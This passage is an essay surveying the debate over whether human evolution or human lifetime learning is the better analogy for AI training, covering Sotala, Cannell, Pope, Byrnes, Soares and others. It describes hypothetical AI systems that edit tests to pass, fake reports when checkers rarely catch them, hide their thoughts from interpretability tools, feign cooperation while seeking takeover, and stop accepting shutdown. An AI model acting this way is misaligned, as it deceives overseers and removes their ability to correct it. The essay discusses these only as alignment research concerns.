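Sotala rejects even that, and argues that fitness measures the strength of selection, not its target. He imagines a breeder selecting for light colour among 100 moths. One version of a gene makes moths light, another makes them dark, and moths with one of each are in between. The breeder picks all 36 light moths, 36 of the 48 in-between ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Dividing the new number of copies by the old gives fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and these fitnesses measure how much he favoured it, so it would be strange to say that he was selecting for fitness. The same arithmetic would apply to natural selection if birds determined which moths survived to breed.

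*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. Jeler describes a related dispute among philosophers of biology in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*. Some define natural selection by differences in fitness, and others by the effect of a trait on reproduction.

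Sotala adds that the traits under selection keep changing. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities, and light ones did better again when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which helps them while their neighbours have no defence. Once all the survivors are immune, bacteria that save energy by making only the antidote do better. Then those that make neither do better, and after that the toxin-making bacteria can return. On this view, humans had no single objective to abandon. Natural selection favoured wanting to have sex, have children, look after them and much else, and people still want all of these things.

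He also doesn't think contraception was much of a break with the past. Foraging peoples have long limited their families, often by infanticide. He quotes an anthropology book that says the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide during one study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia. Children are a burden to foragers, who have fewer of them than farmers, who can put them to work. So people may always have weighed children against other things, and may now be weighing them much as foragers did. This undermines the idea that people had as many children as they could until the pill arrived. But it doesn't show that today's small families help anyone's genes spread, and the Uppsala registers suggest that they don't.

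In the comments, a forum user called leogao agreed that calling fitness the objective is sloppy shorthand, but said the colours of wild moths are not chosen at random. A breeder can pick a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to breed. In the wild, dark moths spread because soot has already made them more likely to survive. He also denied that a changing target makes evolution unlike AI training. When a program such as AlphaGo learns the board game Go by playing against other programs, a trick may earn reward only until its opponents learn to block it. He added that the argument about AI would hold even if people acquired no new drives, as long as their old drives had new consequences.

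Leogao is right about the hat. Someone who knows that moths need to hide from birds can predict what soot will do to them, which a list of past colours alone wouldn't allow. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. But something stays constant for the bacteria too, since whichever type is spreading leaves more descendants than the others.

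In the same exchange, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak version, which is that a drive persists when circumstances change, whether or not it still serves its old purpose, so a trained AI might not keep doing what its makers wanted. The strong version is that human history shows an AI's behaviour will by default depart unrecognisably far from its training goal. He rejects this because most people still want children. Leogao had defended the weak version, so he and Sotala disagree less than it first seemed. Neither version lets us predict how far an AI would depart from its training goal.

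### Counting people instead of genes

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges natural selection by its results. He takes the objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. If an average great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. He accuses Soares of picking at one detail of the design, the lack of a conscious wish for fitness, when the score is all that matters. If intelligence usually broke the link between minds and reproduction, he would also expect the ruins of earlier civilisations, left by dinosaurs or elephants that became too clever to breed. (He concedes that we could not be here to look for ruins if our own ancestors had failed this way.)

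The absence of ruins is weak evidence. Only one species is known to have reached our level of technology, so there may be no ruins simply because others rarely get that far. Commenters made a more serious objection, that natural selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. One commenter, TekhneMakre, imagined a gene A that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes every member of the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A takes over and gene B disappears, even if the species dies out as a result. The trunks in the example above work like gene A.

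Another commenter doubted this measure, because a gene could get a perfect score by taking over a species while cutting it from a million members to ten, which most people would call a failure. Cannell replied that species compete too, so those with ruinous genes tend to vanish, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. His critics accepted that species compete but said that nearly all selection happens among genes within a species. Their argument is stronger, because such a gene would spread even though people, who care about species, would call it a failure.

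Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the size of the human population is little comfort, because people's desires will drift further from their genes' interests as technology improves. Their example in If Anyone Builds It is a treatment that would replace all of a child's DNA and prevent every illness. If all parents accepted it, there could be eight billion healthy people and no human DNA in any of them. Counting people would show no failure, even though the number of human DNA copies had fallen to zero.

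In January 2026, *The evolution argument sucks* objected that natural selection doesn't act on molecules. The word "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or, in an older sense that goes back to Gregor Mendel, a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. The older sense is the one that matters for natural selection. If copies of the molecule counted, animals should pack each cell with spare copies of their DNA, which would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even eject their nuclei. The essay argues that passing on genes just means passing on traits to the next generation.

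So the DNA treatment is a defeat for natural selection only if the treated children can't pass on their traits. If the new machinery is heritable, their families continue and natural selection acts on the new machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify whether it is heritable. The essay also claims that most people want their genes to spread, since they want a future that contains people like themselves. This goes too far, because someone can want such a future and be content for other people to have the children. A commenter under the essay described the situation better, saying that humans produce babies at a rate far above chance and far below the highest possible, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation.

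### The same facts under five objectives

People in this dispute repeatedly cite three facts: there are about eight billion people, birth rates are falling, and few men seek to donate sperm. The table scores each fact under five objectives that someone might attribute to natural selection.

| Objective | About eight billion people | Falling birth rates | Few men seek to donate sperm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
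| Each person's maximum number of gene copies | Irrelevant, since each of them may have had fewer children than possible | Failure, wherever parents could have raised more | Failure, since most men pass up a cheap chance | Clear failure |
| Fitness relative to rivals | Irrelevant, since the rivals multiplied too | Irrelevant if all families shrink alike; otherwise larger families gain | A loss for those who could donate and a gain for those who do | Some people win and others lose |
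| Size of the species | Enormous success | A threat to later scores | Almost irrelevant | Success so far |
| Survival of the species | Success by a wide margin | Harmless unless the decline lasts for many generations | Irrelevant | Success so far |
| Local traits actually selected | A side effect of those traits | Little sign of failure, since people still want sex, children and status | No failure, since no ancestor gained by wanting to donate | Mostly success |

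The sperm banks are strong evidence that evolution failed at the objective in the top row, but they aren't evidence about the bottom three. The population of eight billion matters a great deal if the objective is a large species, but it is irrelevant if the objective is for each person to have as many children as possible. Someone who cites the sperm banks and someone who cites the population can therefore agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, because they assume different objectives.

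Falling birth rates are the fact most likely to change a verdict later. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, instead of the 2.1 needed for a stable population, each generation would be about 71% of the size of the one before, and eight billion people would become about one billion after six generations. If the objective is population size, that would be a steep decline, though there would still be far more people than gorillas. If the objective is survival, the verdict would not have changed yet, because the species would still exist. If it is relative fitness, people with more than 1.5 children would have gained.

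Some of these objectives are too easy to meet. Every species alive today has survived, so a beetle meets the objective of survival as well as we do. The local traits have a similar problem if we infer them from what people now want, because people would then meet the objective whatever they wanted. To avoid this, a biologist would have to work out, without first looking at modern desires, which traits helped our ancestors reproduce. Studies of foragers can only partly help with this.

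Relative fitness best describes what natural selection responds to, because the covariance in the Price equation depends on who has more offspring than whom. But humanity as a whole can't do well or badly by this standard, because relative fitness is each person's number of offspring divided by the average, and the average of the results is always 1. Individuals could still try to outbreed one another, but most plainly don't. That is enough to show that a process can produce minds that don't pursue its objective, but not that something went wrong.

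### What counts as the objective of AI training

AI training has the same ambiguity. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it when its programs pass a set of automatic tests. The objective could be taken to be the literal reward, which is for passing the tests. It could also be good behaviour in the training situations, which is writing programs that really work for the tasks in the training set. Or it could be what the developers intend, which is a model that helps customers with all sorts of software and does no damage.

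A model that secretly edits the tests so that its programs pass fully meets the literal reward objective but fails the other two. Another model might write sound programs throughout training, then later delete a customer's records because they slow its program down. It meets the objectives of literal reward and behaviour in training, and fails only the developers' intention. A model that reports a fault in the tests instead of exploiting it gives up reward but does what the developers intended. So a model's failure to pursue its training objective can be alarming or reassuring, depending on which objective is meant.

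Relative fitness corresponds to the literal reward, since each is the quantity by which the process keeps or strengthens some variants over others. The local traits that natural selection favoured correspond to good behaviour in the training situations. Nothing in natural selection corresponds to the developers' intention, because natural selection has no developers. (Breeders do have intentions, which makes their animals a closer match in this respect.)

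People don't pursue gene copies, and the like-for-like conclusion is that AI systems may not pursue reward. Many developers would be glad of that, since a model that cared only about reward would edit the tests to get it. The popular argument switches to a different pair when it concludes from the same fact that AI systems won't pursue what we want. A pessimist has to compare traits with traits to reach a worrying conclusion. Drives that led to children in one environment lead to fewer in another, and habits that helped users in training might likewise harm them elsewhere. leogao defended this version of the argument and Sotala accepted it, and the objections in this section don't refute it.

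Sotala makes the optimistic argument that training an AI to care about human values is like selecting humans to care about their offspring, which worked. But natural selection favoured real care over imitation because parents who only seemed to care would have had fewer surviving children. A chatbot that only seems to care can earn as much reward as one that does if its score depends only on its answers. The analogy holds only to the extent that the score depends on what actually happens to people.

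Cannell compares the size of the human species with humanity's goals for AI. The closest match for the size of a species is the number of copies of a model in use, and a model can be very popular without being good for anyone. Human genes also spread as humans succeeded because people can't have children in the ordinary way without copying their genes, whether or not they care about them. The DNA treatment matters to the argument because it imagines people who no longer need their genes. AI systems need people while people run the power stations and build the chips, but nothing guarantees that this will last.

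## Learning within a human lifetime

The argument from human evolution treats natural selection as the counterpart of AI training. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the research institute Astera, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares training with what happens to one brain as a person grows up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn almost any intellectual work a person can.) In his comparison, natural selection corresponds to the engineers, the genome to the code they write before training, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained model.

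Pope makes nearly the same comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview, and adds more parts. The two versions combine like this:

| In a person | In an AI system | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Engineers | Produces the instructions for learning |
| Genome | Training code | Sets up the learner, its rewards and the rule by which it changes |
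| A life's experience | Training run | Changes the learner |
| Connections between neurons | Weights | Store what the learner has picked up |
| Firing of neurons | Activations, the numbers a network computes from each input | Apply what is stored to the present situation |

A genome affects how brain regions connect, which experiences feel good, and how connections between neurons change with experience. It doesn't contain facts like the way to the nearest bakery, which a person has to learn and her children will have to learn again. Pope thinks people learn the vast majority of what they know, do and value. He allows for exceptions, such as the circuits that regulate heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove.

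### How a child comes to like ice cream

If Pope is right, natural selection could shape the learning process and the reward circuits, but not the values themselves. He uses ice cream as an example. Natural selection linked the tastes of sugar, fat and salt to reward circuits. When a girl tries ice cream much later, these circuits fire and her brain strengthens whatever led her to the ice cream van, so the next time she hears its chimes she runs for her coins. She learned this during an upbringing that included ice cream, rather than being trained on gazelle meat and then released among ice cream vans.

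This matters because forecasters want to know how a trained system will behave in a new situation. Hunters on the savannah and people in modern cities are two sets of brains that began much alike and learned from different experiences, rather than one trained system in two situations. Pope expects two separately trained systems to differ more than a single system does when its surroundings change, so the usual argument makes AI look less predictable than it is. (Pope also relies on the difference between genomes and brains in his essay on sudden gains in ability.) The only lesson he draws from ice cream is that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward models and don't know exactly what those models reward.

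A commenter under *My Objections* thought this missed the problem. Even if developers never reward a bad action in training, an AI might later discover one that never came up, just as people discovered ice cream. The strength of this objection depends on whether the AI keeps learning. If its weights stay fixed after training, it can't acquire a new taste the way the girl did, though its old habits may still do harm in new situations. If it keeps learning from a reward function that engineers wrote, it can. Natural selection shaped what tastes good before anyone had made ice cream, and the engineers will likewise have decided what to reward before the AI discovers new actions. Pope's account therefore explains the ice cream example, but the example still warns of the danger of fixing rewards in advance.

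### Byrnes's three conditions

Byrnes says when the comparison with evolution would be a good one. AGI would have to come about in a way that met three conditions:

1. Engineers run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so that engineers look at the result and can't tell how it works.
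3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and can work out new things without the outer algorithm running.

Human evolution meets all three conditions. For instance, a person can work out the answer to a hard question without any further evolution. Byrnes expects AGI to meet at most two. The second condition fails if engineers design the learning algorithm and let a search adjust only a few of its settings. The third fails if the AGI has to keep learning in order to think, as a human brain must to keep track of a conversation.

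Byrnes's reasons come partly from the history of engineering. People made flying machines by studying birds and air, then building and testing designs, not by breeding them. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks automated search is best for finding programs that need little computing power to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. But learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each trial of a new one took a month, ten years would allow 120 trials, which is enough to adjust some settings but far too few for a blind search to design an algorithm from nothing.

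The argument is weakest for language models. GPT-3 learned a great deal in training and then answered questions with its weights fixed, so it at least partly met the third condition. Byrnes doubted that such a model could keep building new understanding indefinitely, but he called this probably the weakest part of his discussion of the possible routes to AGI. Language models have since become much better at handling unfamiliar problems with fixed weights, so this weakness matters more than it did in 2021. Charlie Steiner made a related point in an answer to the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), suggesting that evolution might be the better comparison for future systems that learn how to learn.

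Even so, language models don't fit the evolutionary comparison well. Their training puts facts about chemistry and French grammar directly into the weights, whereas natural selection never put much knowledge of that kind into a genome. Models acquire their knowledge roughly as a growing brain does, but unlike a brain, they stop changing after training.

### What people come to want

If the comparison with a lifetime is right, people should come to value the things that brought them reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley where Alex Turner then worked, summarises a theory of this kind by Pope and Turner (the TurnTrout of the coffee example). Suppose a man tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile triggers reward, and his brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, such as the decision to meet his friend or to tell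 the joke. After enough evenings like this, he has an inclination towards his friend's company that is active only in some situations. Pope and Turner call such an inclination a shard, and propose that a person's values consist of many of them.

Children brought up on very spicy food often love it, and few people are homesick for a town they have never lived in. Such cases fit the comparison, but they don't show how much the genome determines in advance. In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes mentions a rival school, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school, and that this explains some of their disagreements with him. The squirrels that hoard nuts from birth support that school's view, at least for squirrels. The genome determines more in such an animal than a training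 program does in an AI, so the comparison works better for a woman's wish to become a barrister, which no gene could specify.

People should also seldom want the reward signal for itself, because a brain strengthens the thoughts that came before a reward. The man in the example was thinking about his friend, not about his reward circuits. Most people do seem to be like this. Parents don't look after a baby because they have worked out that it is the easiest way to stimulate their brains, and most people never try heroin, even if they believe it would be very pleasant. Pope's own example is weaker. Brains learn to predict what they are about to see, yet he says nobody sits in a dark room to predict it perfectly. A commenter replied that the conversations around him in a history class at school had bothered him so much that he wanted less to happen. Pope later conceded that he had overclaimed,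 since brains may reward some kinds of predictability.

Addiction is a more serious exception. Cocaine and heroin act on the reward system fairly directly, and some users give up jobs and families for them. Users usually start wanting the drug only after they have taken it, as the theory predicts. Language models may differ from people here because their training data describes their own kind of training, so they could in principle connect the reward with the idea of reward from the start.

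Another commenter on Pope's post, replying to Yudkowsky's claim that human evolution is the only known case of its kind, said that people's values also fail to match the human reward system, and that this has happened billions of times. Human lives do give us more cases to study than species do, but all those people's brains grew from very similar genomes, with similar circuits for hunger, pain and company. We can therefore learn a lot from them about how one design turns out in different surroundings, but much less about what would happen with a newly written reward function.

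The third prediction is that people should differ widely, because no two have the same experiences. People do differ widely, including in what they care about most. One person gives up meat to spare animals she'll never meet, while another enjoys bullfights. Pope expects AI models to vary less than people, because most developers train them on much the same text. However, some human differences come from differences in the learners themselves rather than in their experiences.

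Psychopathy shows that a capable human brain doesn't become kind simply by growing up among people. Psychopaths have a lasting lack of concern for others, often together with charm and a readiness to deceive. Many have normal intelligence and know what hurts people. Some had brutal childhoods, but others have kind siblings from the same home, and twin studies attribute a good part of the variation in psychopathy to genes. Something has to make other people's happiness and distress matter to a brain, and in most of us it is probably innate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, following Byrnes, describes the brain as having a part that can learn almost anything and a mostly hardwired part that sets its rewards. On that description, a psychopath's learning part could be working perfectly.

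### Small genomes and large models

Natural selection also had far less space to work with than gradient descent has. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, human DNA consists of about 3 billion units called bases. There are four kinds of base, so each can store 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes, and a lot of it is repetitive. The same page discusses Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. At 16 bits each, its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, 1,080 times as much as human DNA.

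Neither figure measures useful information exactly, because much of the DNA does little and engineers can often store weights in fewer bits with little loss. The two figures also belong to different rows of the table above, since they compare what natural selection could adjust with what gradient descent adjusts. If we instead compare a model's weights with a brain's connections, the brain has more. Byrnes puts the number of connections in the human neocortex at more than 100 trillion, over 30,000 for every base in the genome. He later added a correction saying that the number of connections is not the amount of stored information, but he still thinks almost all of a person's knowledge must come from learning.

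Optimists also point to the small genome to explain why natural selection failed to give people the goal of spreading their genes. The genome had little room for instructions that would locate this idea in a brain and connect it to motivation, whereas gradient descent can adjust every parameter in a network. Pope accepts that the genome is a bottleneck, but thinks it matters more that natural selection tuned a learning process while gradient descent tunes what a network has learned.

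Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson. They argue that early humans did better if others thought them good friends, but the genome had no room for the detailed instructions a perfect fraud would have needed about whom to deceive and when it was safe. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge which lies would help them. It took fewer genes to make people who really liked their friends. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without anything like friendship behind it. If they are right, the genome's limited capacity is one reason people are as good as they are.

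The two readings are compatible, because a process with more room can install a goal more precisely but can also install a more elaborate fake. The second reading has a problem, though. Its proponents mention that lions kill other lions' cubs, and a lion's genome has no more room than ours, so a small genome clearly isn't enough to produce friendliness. Psychopaths also show that a human genome has enough room for someone to fake friendliness quite convincingly. At most, a small genome helped in a species whose members already depended on one another.

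The argument also requires natural selection to favour simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Pope disputes this. He says gradient descent is also strongly biased towards simplicity, and that he wouldn't know which method would produce the simpler result if both trained the same network. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent has some such bias, so the dispute is over how strong it is. If real honesty is simpler to learn than a long list of safe lies, training may find honesty first, even in a network large enough to hold the list.

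### Missing instincts and human text

Some optimists want developers to learn from the process that produces human values, rather than list the values. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) points out that human values exist and guide people's actions, so a general intelligence can be at least partly aligned with a moral code. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope compared the two approaches to ways of copying a painting. A machine that reproduces only the painting's look will miss the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Someone who repeats what the painter did will get some of these partly right, even without knowing that they mattered.

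Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we don't know enough about the process to repeat it. Biologists are still guessing how friendship and honesty evolved, and their guesses probably leave out at least one vital cause. Copying most of a process can produce something very different if the missing part was essential. Psychopathy suggests that this can happen even when nearly all the ingredients are present. They add in *Human Values Are Contingent* that an AI can do the same work by different means, as a robot arm works well without blood. An AI might cooperate, plan and keep promises when that is useful, without the feelings that lead people to do these things.

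Developers have one big advantage over parents because they choose the reward function, and if the results are bad they can change it and train again. A parent can praise or scold a child but can't change which experiences her brain finds rewarding. However, natural selection has tested human reward circuits over an enormous number of lives, and most of the people who have them care about somebody. A new reward function hasn't been tested this way, and its developers can easily leave out something that every baby is born with.

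The text that AI models learn from might make up for some of the instincts they lack. Pope argues that what a system learns from shapes it more than the details of its learning algorithm do, so training on human writing should make AI minds more like human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that predicting people is different from living like them. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box who has to predict conversations between very alien creatures, with trillions of examples to study. They argue that a model can predict what a friend will say without being friendly, just as a person can predict what a drunk will say without getting drunk.

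That is a good objection to the idea that a model must share the values it can describe, but the writing may still affect the model's own behaviour. Developers later train the model to produce one character's answers, and a considerate character is much easier to build from material that contains millions of considerate people. Pope similarly says that developers can most easily give models goals that many examples show people pursuing. Researchers will have to test models to find out whether those that learned consideration this way stay considerate when tempted not to be, because no child has ever learned it from text alone.

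### Why Byrnes still expects reward design to be hard

Byrnes rejects the evolutionary comparison, but he has become much more pessimistic about AI safety. In 2021 he said he had no idea whether his alternative made safe AGI easier or harder to develop. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning agents with general intelligence will be much harder to align than today's language models, and that nobody has a good solution. In the 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, the host introduces him as someone who still expects ruthless, sociopathic superintelligence.

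He gives his reasons in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI that he revised in January 2026. Engineers have to turn what they want into code, and the AI will learn from the code as written. He tells the story of a Soviet shoe factory that earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made tiny ones. A program that learned to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game forever. These are cases of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop matching what people wanted once someone optimises for it. Even a perfect reward function would leave the problem of inner misalignment.

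Like Ngo and colleagues, Byrnes doesn't expect the AI's understanding of what its engineers meant to solve this. He borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive, prove that they created us, and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them and still refuse. The engineers also can't just reward the AI, say by pressing a button, whenever it does what they meant, because it might learn to value the button and force them to press it.

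Byrnes is most worried about rewards that depend only on what an AI visibly does, which he calls behaviourist. *Reward Function Design*, a companion essay, argues that such rewards will eventually lead to AI that pretends to be cooperative while looking for a chance to take over. An invented example shows part of the difficulty. An AI earns 1 point for a report that its checkers accept, nothing for admitting failure, and −5 if they catch it making up results. If it can do the task honestly 40% of the time, honesty earns 0.4 points on average. If the checkers catch 5% of made-up reports, faking earns 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7. Raising the penalty to 20 points cuts that to −0.05, so honesty earns more. But the penalty also gives the AI a reason to lie better, because if the checkers catch only 1% of made-up reports, faking earns 0.79 even with the higher penalty.

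People's social instincts seem to respond to more than visible results. Someone who has secretly cheated a friend can feel awful just thinking about it, though nobody will ever know. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a reward can depend on what a mind is thinking, and he regards rewards of this kind as the only hope for brain-like AGI. Engineers might, for example, use tools that read an AI's internal states and base its reward partly on the results. He says many such plans would fail, and one obvious danger is that the AI might learn to have thoughts that the tools misread.

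He doesn't think the good behaviour of language models refutes him. He argues that they get most of their abilities, along with a good deal of human common sense, by imitating human writing. A coding assistant asked to make sure a file has no memory leaks won't normally delete everything in the file. He expects AGI to work differently, because he doubts that imitation can take a system far beyond what people already know. That doubt gets harder to defend as language models improve. But part of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning, and the more developers rely on it, the more his worries about rewards apply to language models too.

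His argument is strongest against the hope that a simple reward and a lot of intelligence will produce kindness. It is weaker as a forecast of ruthless AI, because it depends partly on the fact that nobody has found a better reward function yet, and he thinks people have searched too narrow a range. Most human brains already contain a reward function that works tolerably well, but nobody can yet describe it precisely enough to program it.

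## Human culture: sudden growth and customs that spread

A woman who finds a better way to bake bread can teach her children and neighbours, who can improve on it and keep using it after she dies. Anthropologists use "culture" for everything that people learn from one another in this way. Humans became powerful quickly once culture took off, and some forecasters expect something similar from AI. Culture is also an optimisation process, because people copy some customs more than others. The customs that spread are not always good for the people who follow them.

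### Soares's prediction

Soares introduced the name "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some team's AI will begin to handle problems far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it won't need practice at its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without natural selection for skill at rocket engineering. He expects its good behaviour to fail at about the same time.

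Soares imagines a company called OpenMind whose engineers train an AI to pursue goals they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, to leave the Minecraft landscape alone, and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and the engineers decide that it was easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly improve. It still follows its training not to talk itself out of bad news, but it no longer follows its training to accept being shut down.

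He expects the two kinds of training to have different results because many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately, while nothing comparable pulls it towards one particular goal. The lessons are the same because the same facts and logic underlie all the tasks. An AI that wants to cure malaria and an AI that wants to cover the world with statues both need sound chemistry, and both have a reason to avoid being shut down.

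Soares cites humans as evidence that such a leap happens. Natural selection had been improving animals for hundreds of millions of years when one species started building machines that fly faster and higher, and carry heavier cargo, than any other species can. He acknowledges that some readers would attribute this to culture and add that an AI can't beat us with something we already have, but he doesn't argue with this reply.

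### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope made the reply in detail a year later. In an ordinary animal species, the members of each generation learn all their lives, and their learning is lost when they die. The genome carries some information forward, but it changes only slightly each generation, as some animals leave more young than others. Humans go through the same cycle, except that they teach the next generation part of what they know, so their children start with better material to learn from than they had themselves.

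This matters so much because brains learn far faster than genomes change. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as the genome. These figures are guesses, and they count updates rather than useful knowledge. Children mostly learn things that every other child also learns, such as how to walk, and this adds nothing to shared knowledge. But even if Pope's estimate is a thousand times too high, culture still advances about a hundred times as fast as the genome.

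On his account, our ancestors' brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, but this made a large difference only once knowledge began to accumulate instead of being lost at each person's death. AI developers have no similar waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into a single large training run rather than letting a model learn for billions of steps, deleting it, and then making one small change to the training code.

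AI developers do start each new model from scratch, but even perfect reuse of the old work would not help much, because each leading model uses much more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest. Researchers have also tried training with one learning process inside another. Pope mentions a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one. Later work got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner part.

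Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast in other ways. AI systems might speed up AI research, with a sharp acceleration around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they might gather their own training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biology experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly make use of a huge amount of learning that had been going to waste. Early forms of both already exist, so researchers can study the dangers in advance.

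He also doubts the second half of Soares's prediction. He lists eight methods for making AI behave well and eleven recent advances in what AI can do, and he doesn't expect a catastrophic clash in any of the 88 combinations. For example, he expects methods of training on human feedback to carry over when developers better balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, and he wants researchers to measure how much the others interfere. This is reasonable evidence about the kind of advance engineers have made so far, but Soares would accept all of it, since he predicts that methods will work on weaker systems and then stop working.

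### Animals that teach their young

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments under Pope's essay that animals do pass on what they have learned. Young animals of many species learn by watching their parents. If passing on knowledge were enough to cause explosive growth, he argued, those species should have built civilisations too.

Pope answered that these other channels already carry as much information as they can. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation, and young animals also learn 50 units from their parents. After 100 generations the species has 150 units, and after 200 it has 250. Every generation learns the same 50 units from its parents, so the total still grows by only one unit per generation. If each human generation instead adds ten new units of knowledge to what it inherited, the total is over 1,000 after 100 generations and keeps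 rising at the faster rate.

That answers the objection about civilisations, but it doesn't explain why the human channel never filled up. Kulveit thinks "we do not actually understand what exactly happened with humans." He listed several possible explanations, including a contest to outwit other people that drove brains to grow, and a kind of self-domestication in which people who got on with others did better.

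Another possible explanation for the sudden growth of human culture is that ideas spread like a virus. If every 100 people who know a trick teach it to 95 others, then after 100 generations less than 1% of the original number will know it. If they teach it to 105, more than 130 times the original number will. A slightly better memory or a slightly larger band could be enough to move a species from losing tricks to spreading them. If this is how human culture took off, a small improvement had a huge effect, and a similar threshold for AI is harder to rule out.

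Pope's defenders in the comments cited *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. One of them said that in the studies Henrich reports, young children did no better than young chimpanzees on most mental tests, but did far better when they could solve the problem by copying someone. This suggests that copying is a large part of what makes people special today. As Kulveit pointed out, it is weaker evidence about how the jump began, because culture has been shaping human bodies and brains ever since.

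The opening of a channel between generations also doesn't fully explain the timing. Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago and had spread out of Africa by about 55,000 years ago, but farming is only about 12,000 years old, and people had been teaching their children for a very long time by then. A commenter called yefreitor said that Pope had explained the first human jump but not the second, in which farming societies left all the others behind. Another commenter noted that farming began independently in six places within a few thousand years, and thought human brains must have been reorganising in the meantime. The end of the last ice age is a simpler explanation.

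### Whether the jump is evidence at all

Pope had claimed that once we know why human progress suddenly sped up, and that the cause is missing from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asked readers to imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years of slow, steady progress, and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argued that anyone who learned this would surely worry less about AI, so what really happened must be a reason to worry more.

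Pope replied that a fact is evidence for a theory only if the fact is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Soares's theory is that optimisation processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns. Pope thinks the human jump was almost certain whether or not that tendency exists, because evolution wasted what individuals learned. He called Mowshowitz's imagined history close to impossible.

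How strongly the human jump supports Soares's general tendency depends on how close to certain the jump was without it. Suppose someone initially gives the tendency a 50% chance and thinks it would have guaranteed a human jump. If a jump was guaranteed without it too, learning that humans jumped leaves the estimate at 50%. If a jump had an 80% chance without it, the estimate rises to about 56%, and if the chance was only 50%, to about 67%. So Mowshowitz is right that the human jump is some evidence for the tendency, unless we are sure of Pope's explanation, and Kulveit gave good reasons not to be. But it isn't strong evidence if Pope's explanation is even roughly correct.

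The two men also used the term "sharp left turn" differently. Mowshowitz thought that AI systems speeding up AI research would be a sharp enough left turn. He also compared AI systems choosing their own training data to people preparing lessons for their children, and Pope granted that these were moderately similar. But Pope said that a sharp left turn has to include a breakdown of good behaviour, and that fast progress alone doesn't show that such a breakdown would follow.

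### AI that learns on its own

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks AI could still make a sudden jump like the one humans made. He argues that progress needs people to come up with ideas and pass them on, to keep the ones that make sense, and to build on those without limit. Pope's essay deals mostly with passing ideas on, which language models already do very well, but Byrnes thinks the rest matters at least as much.

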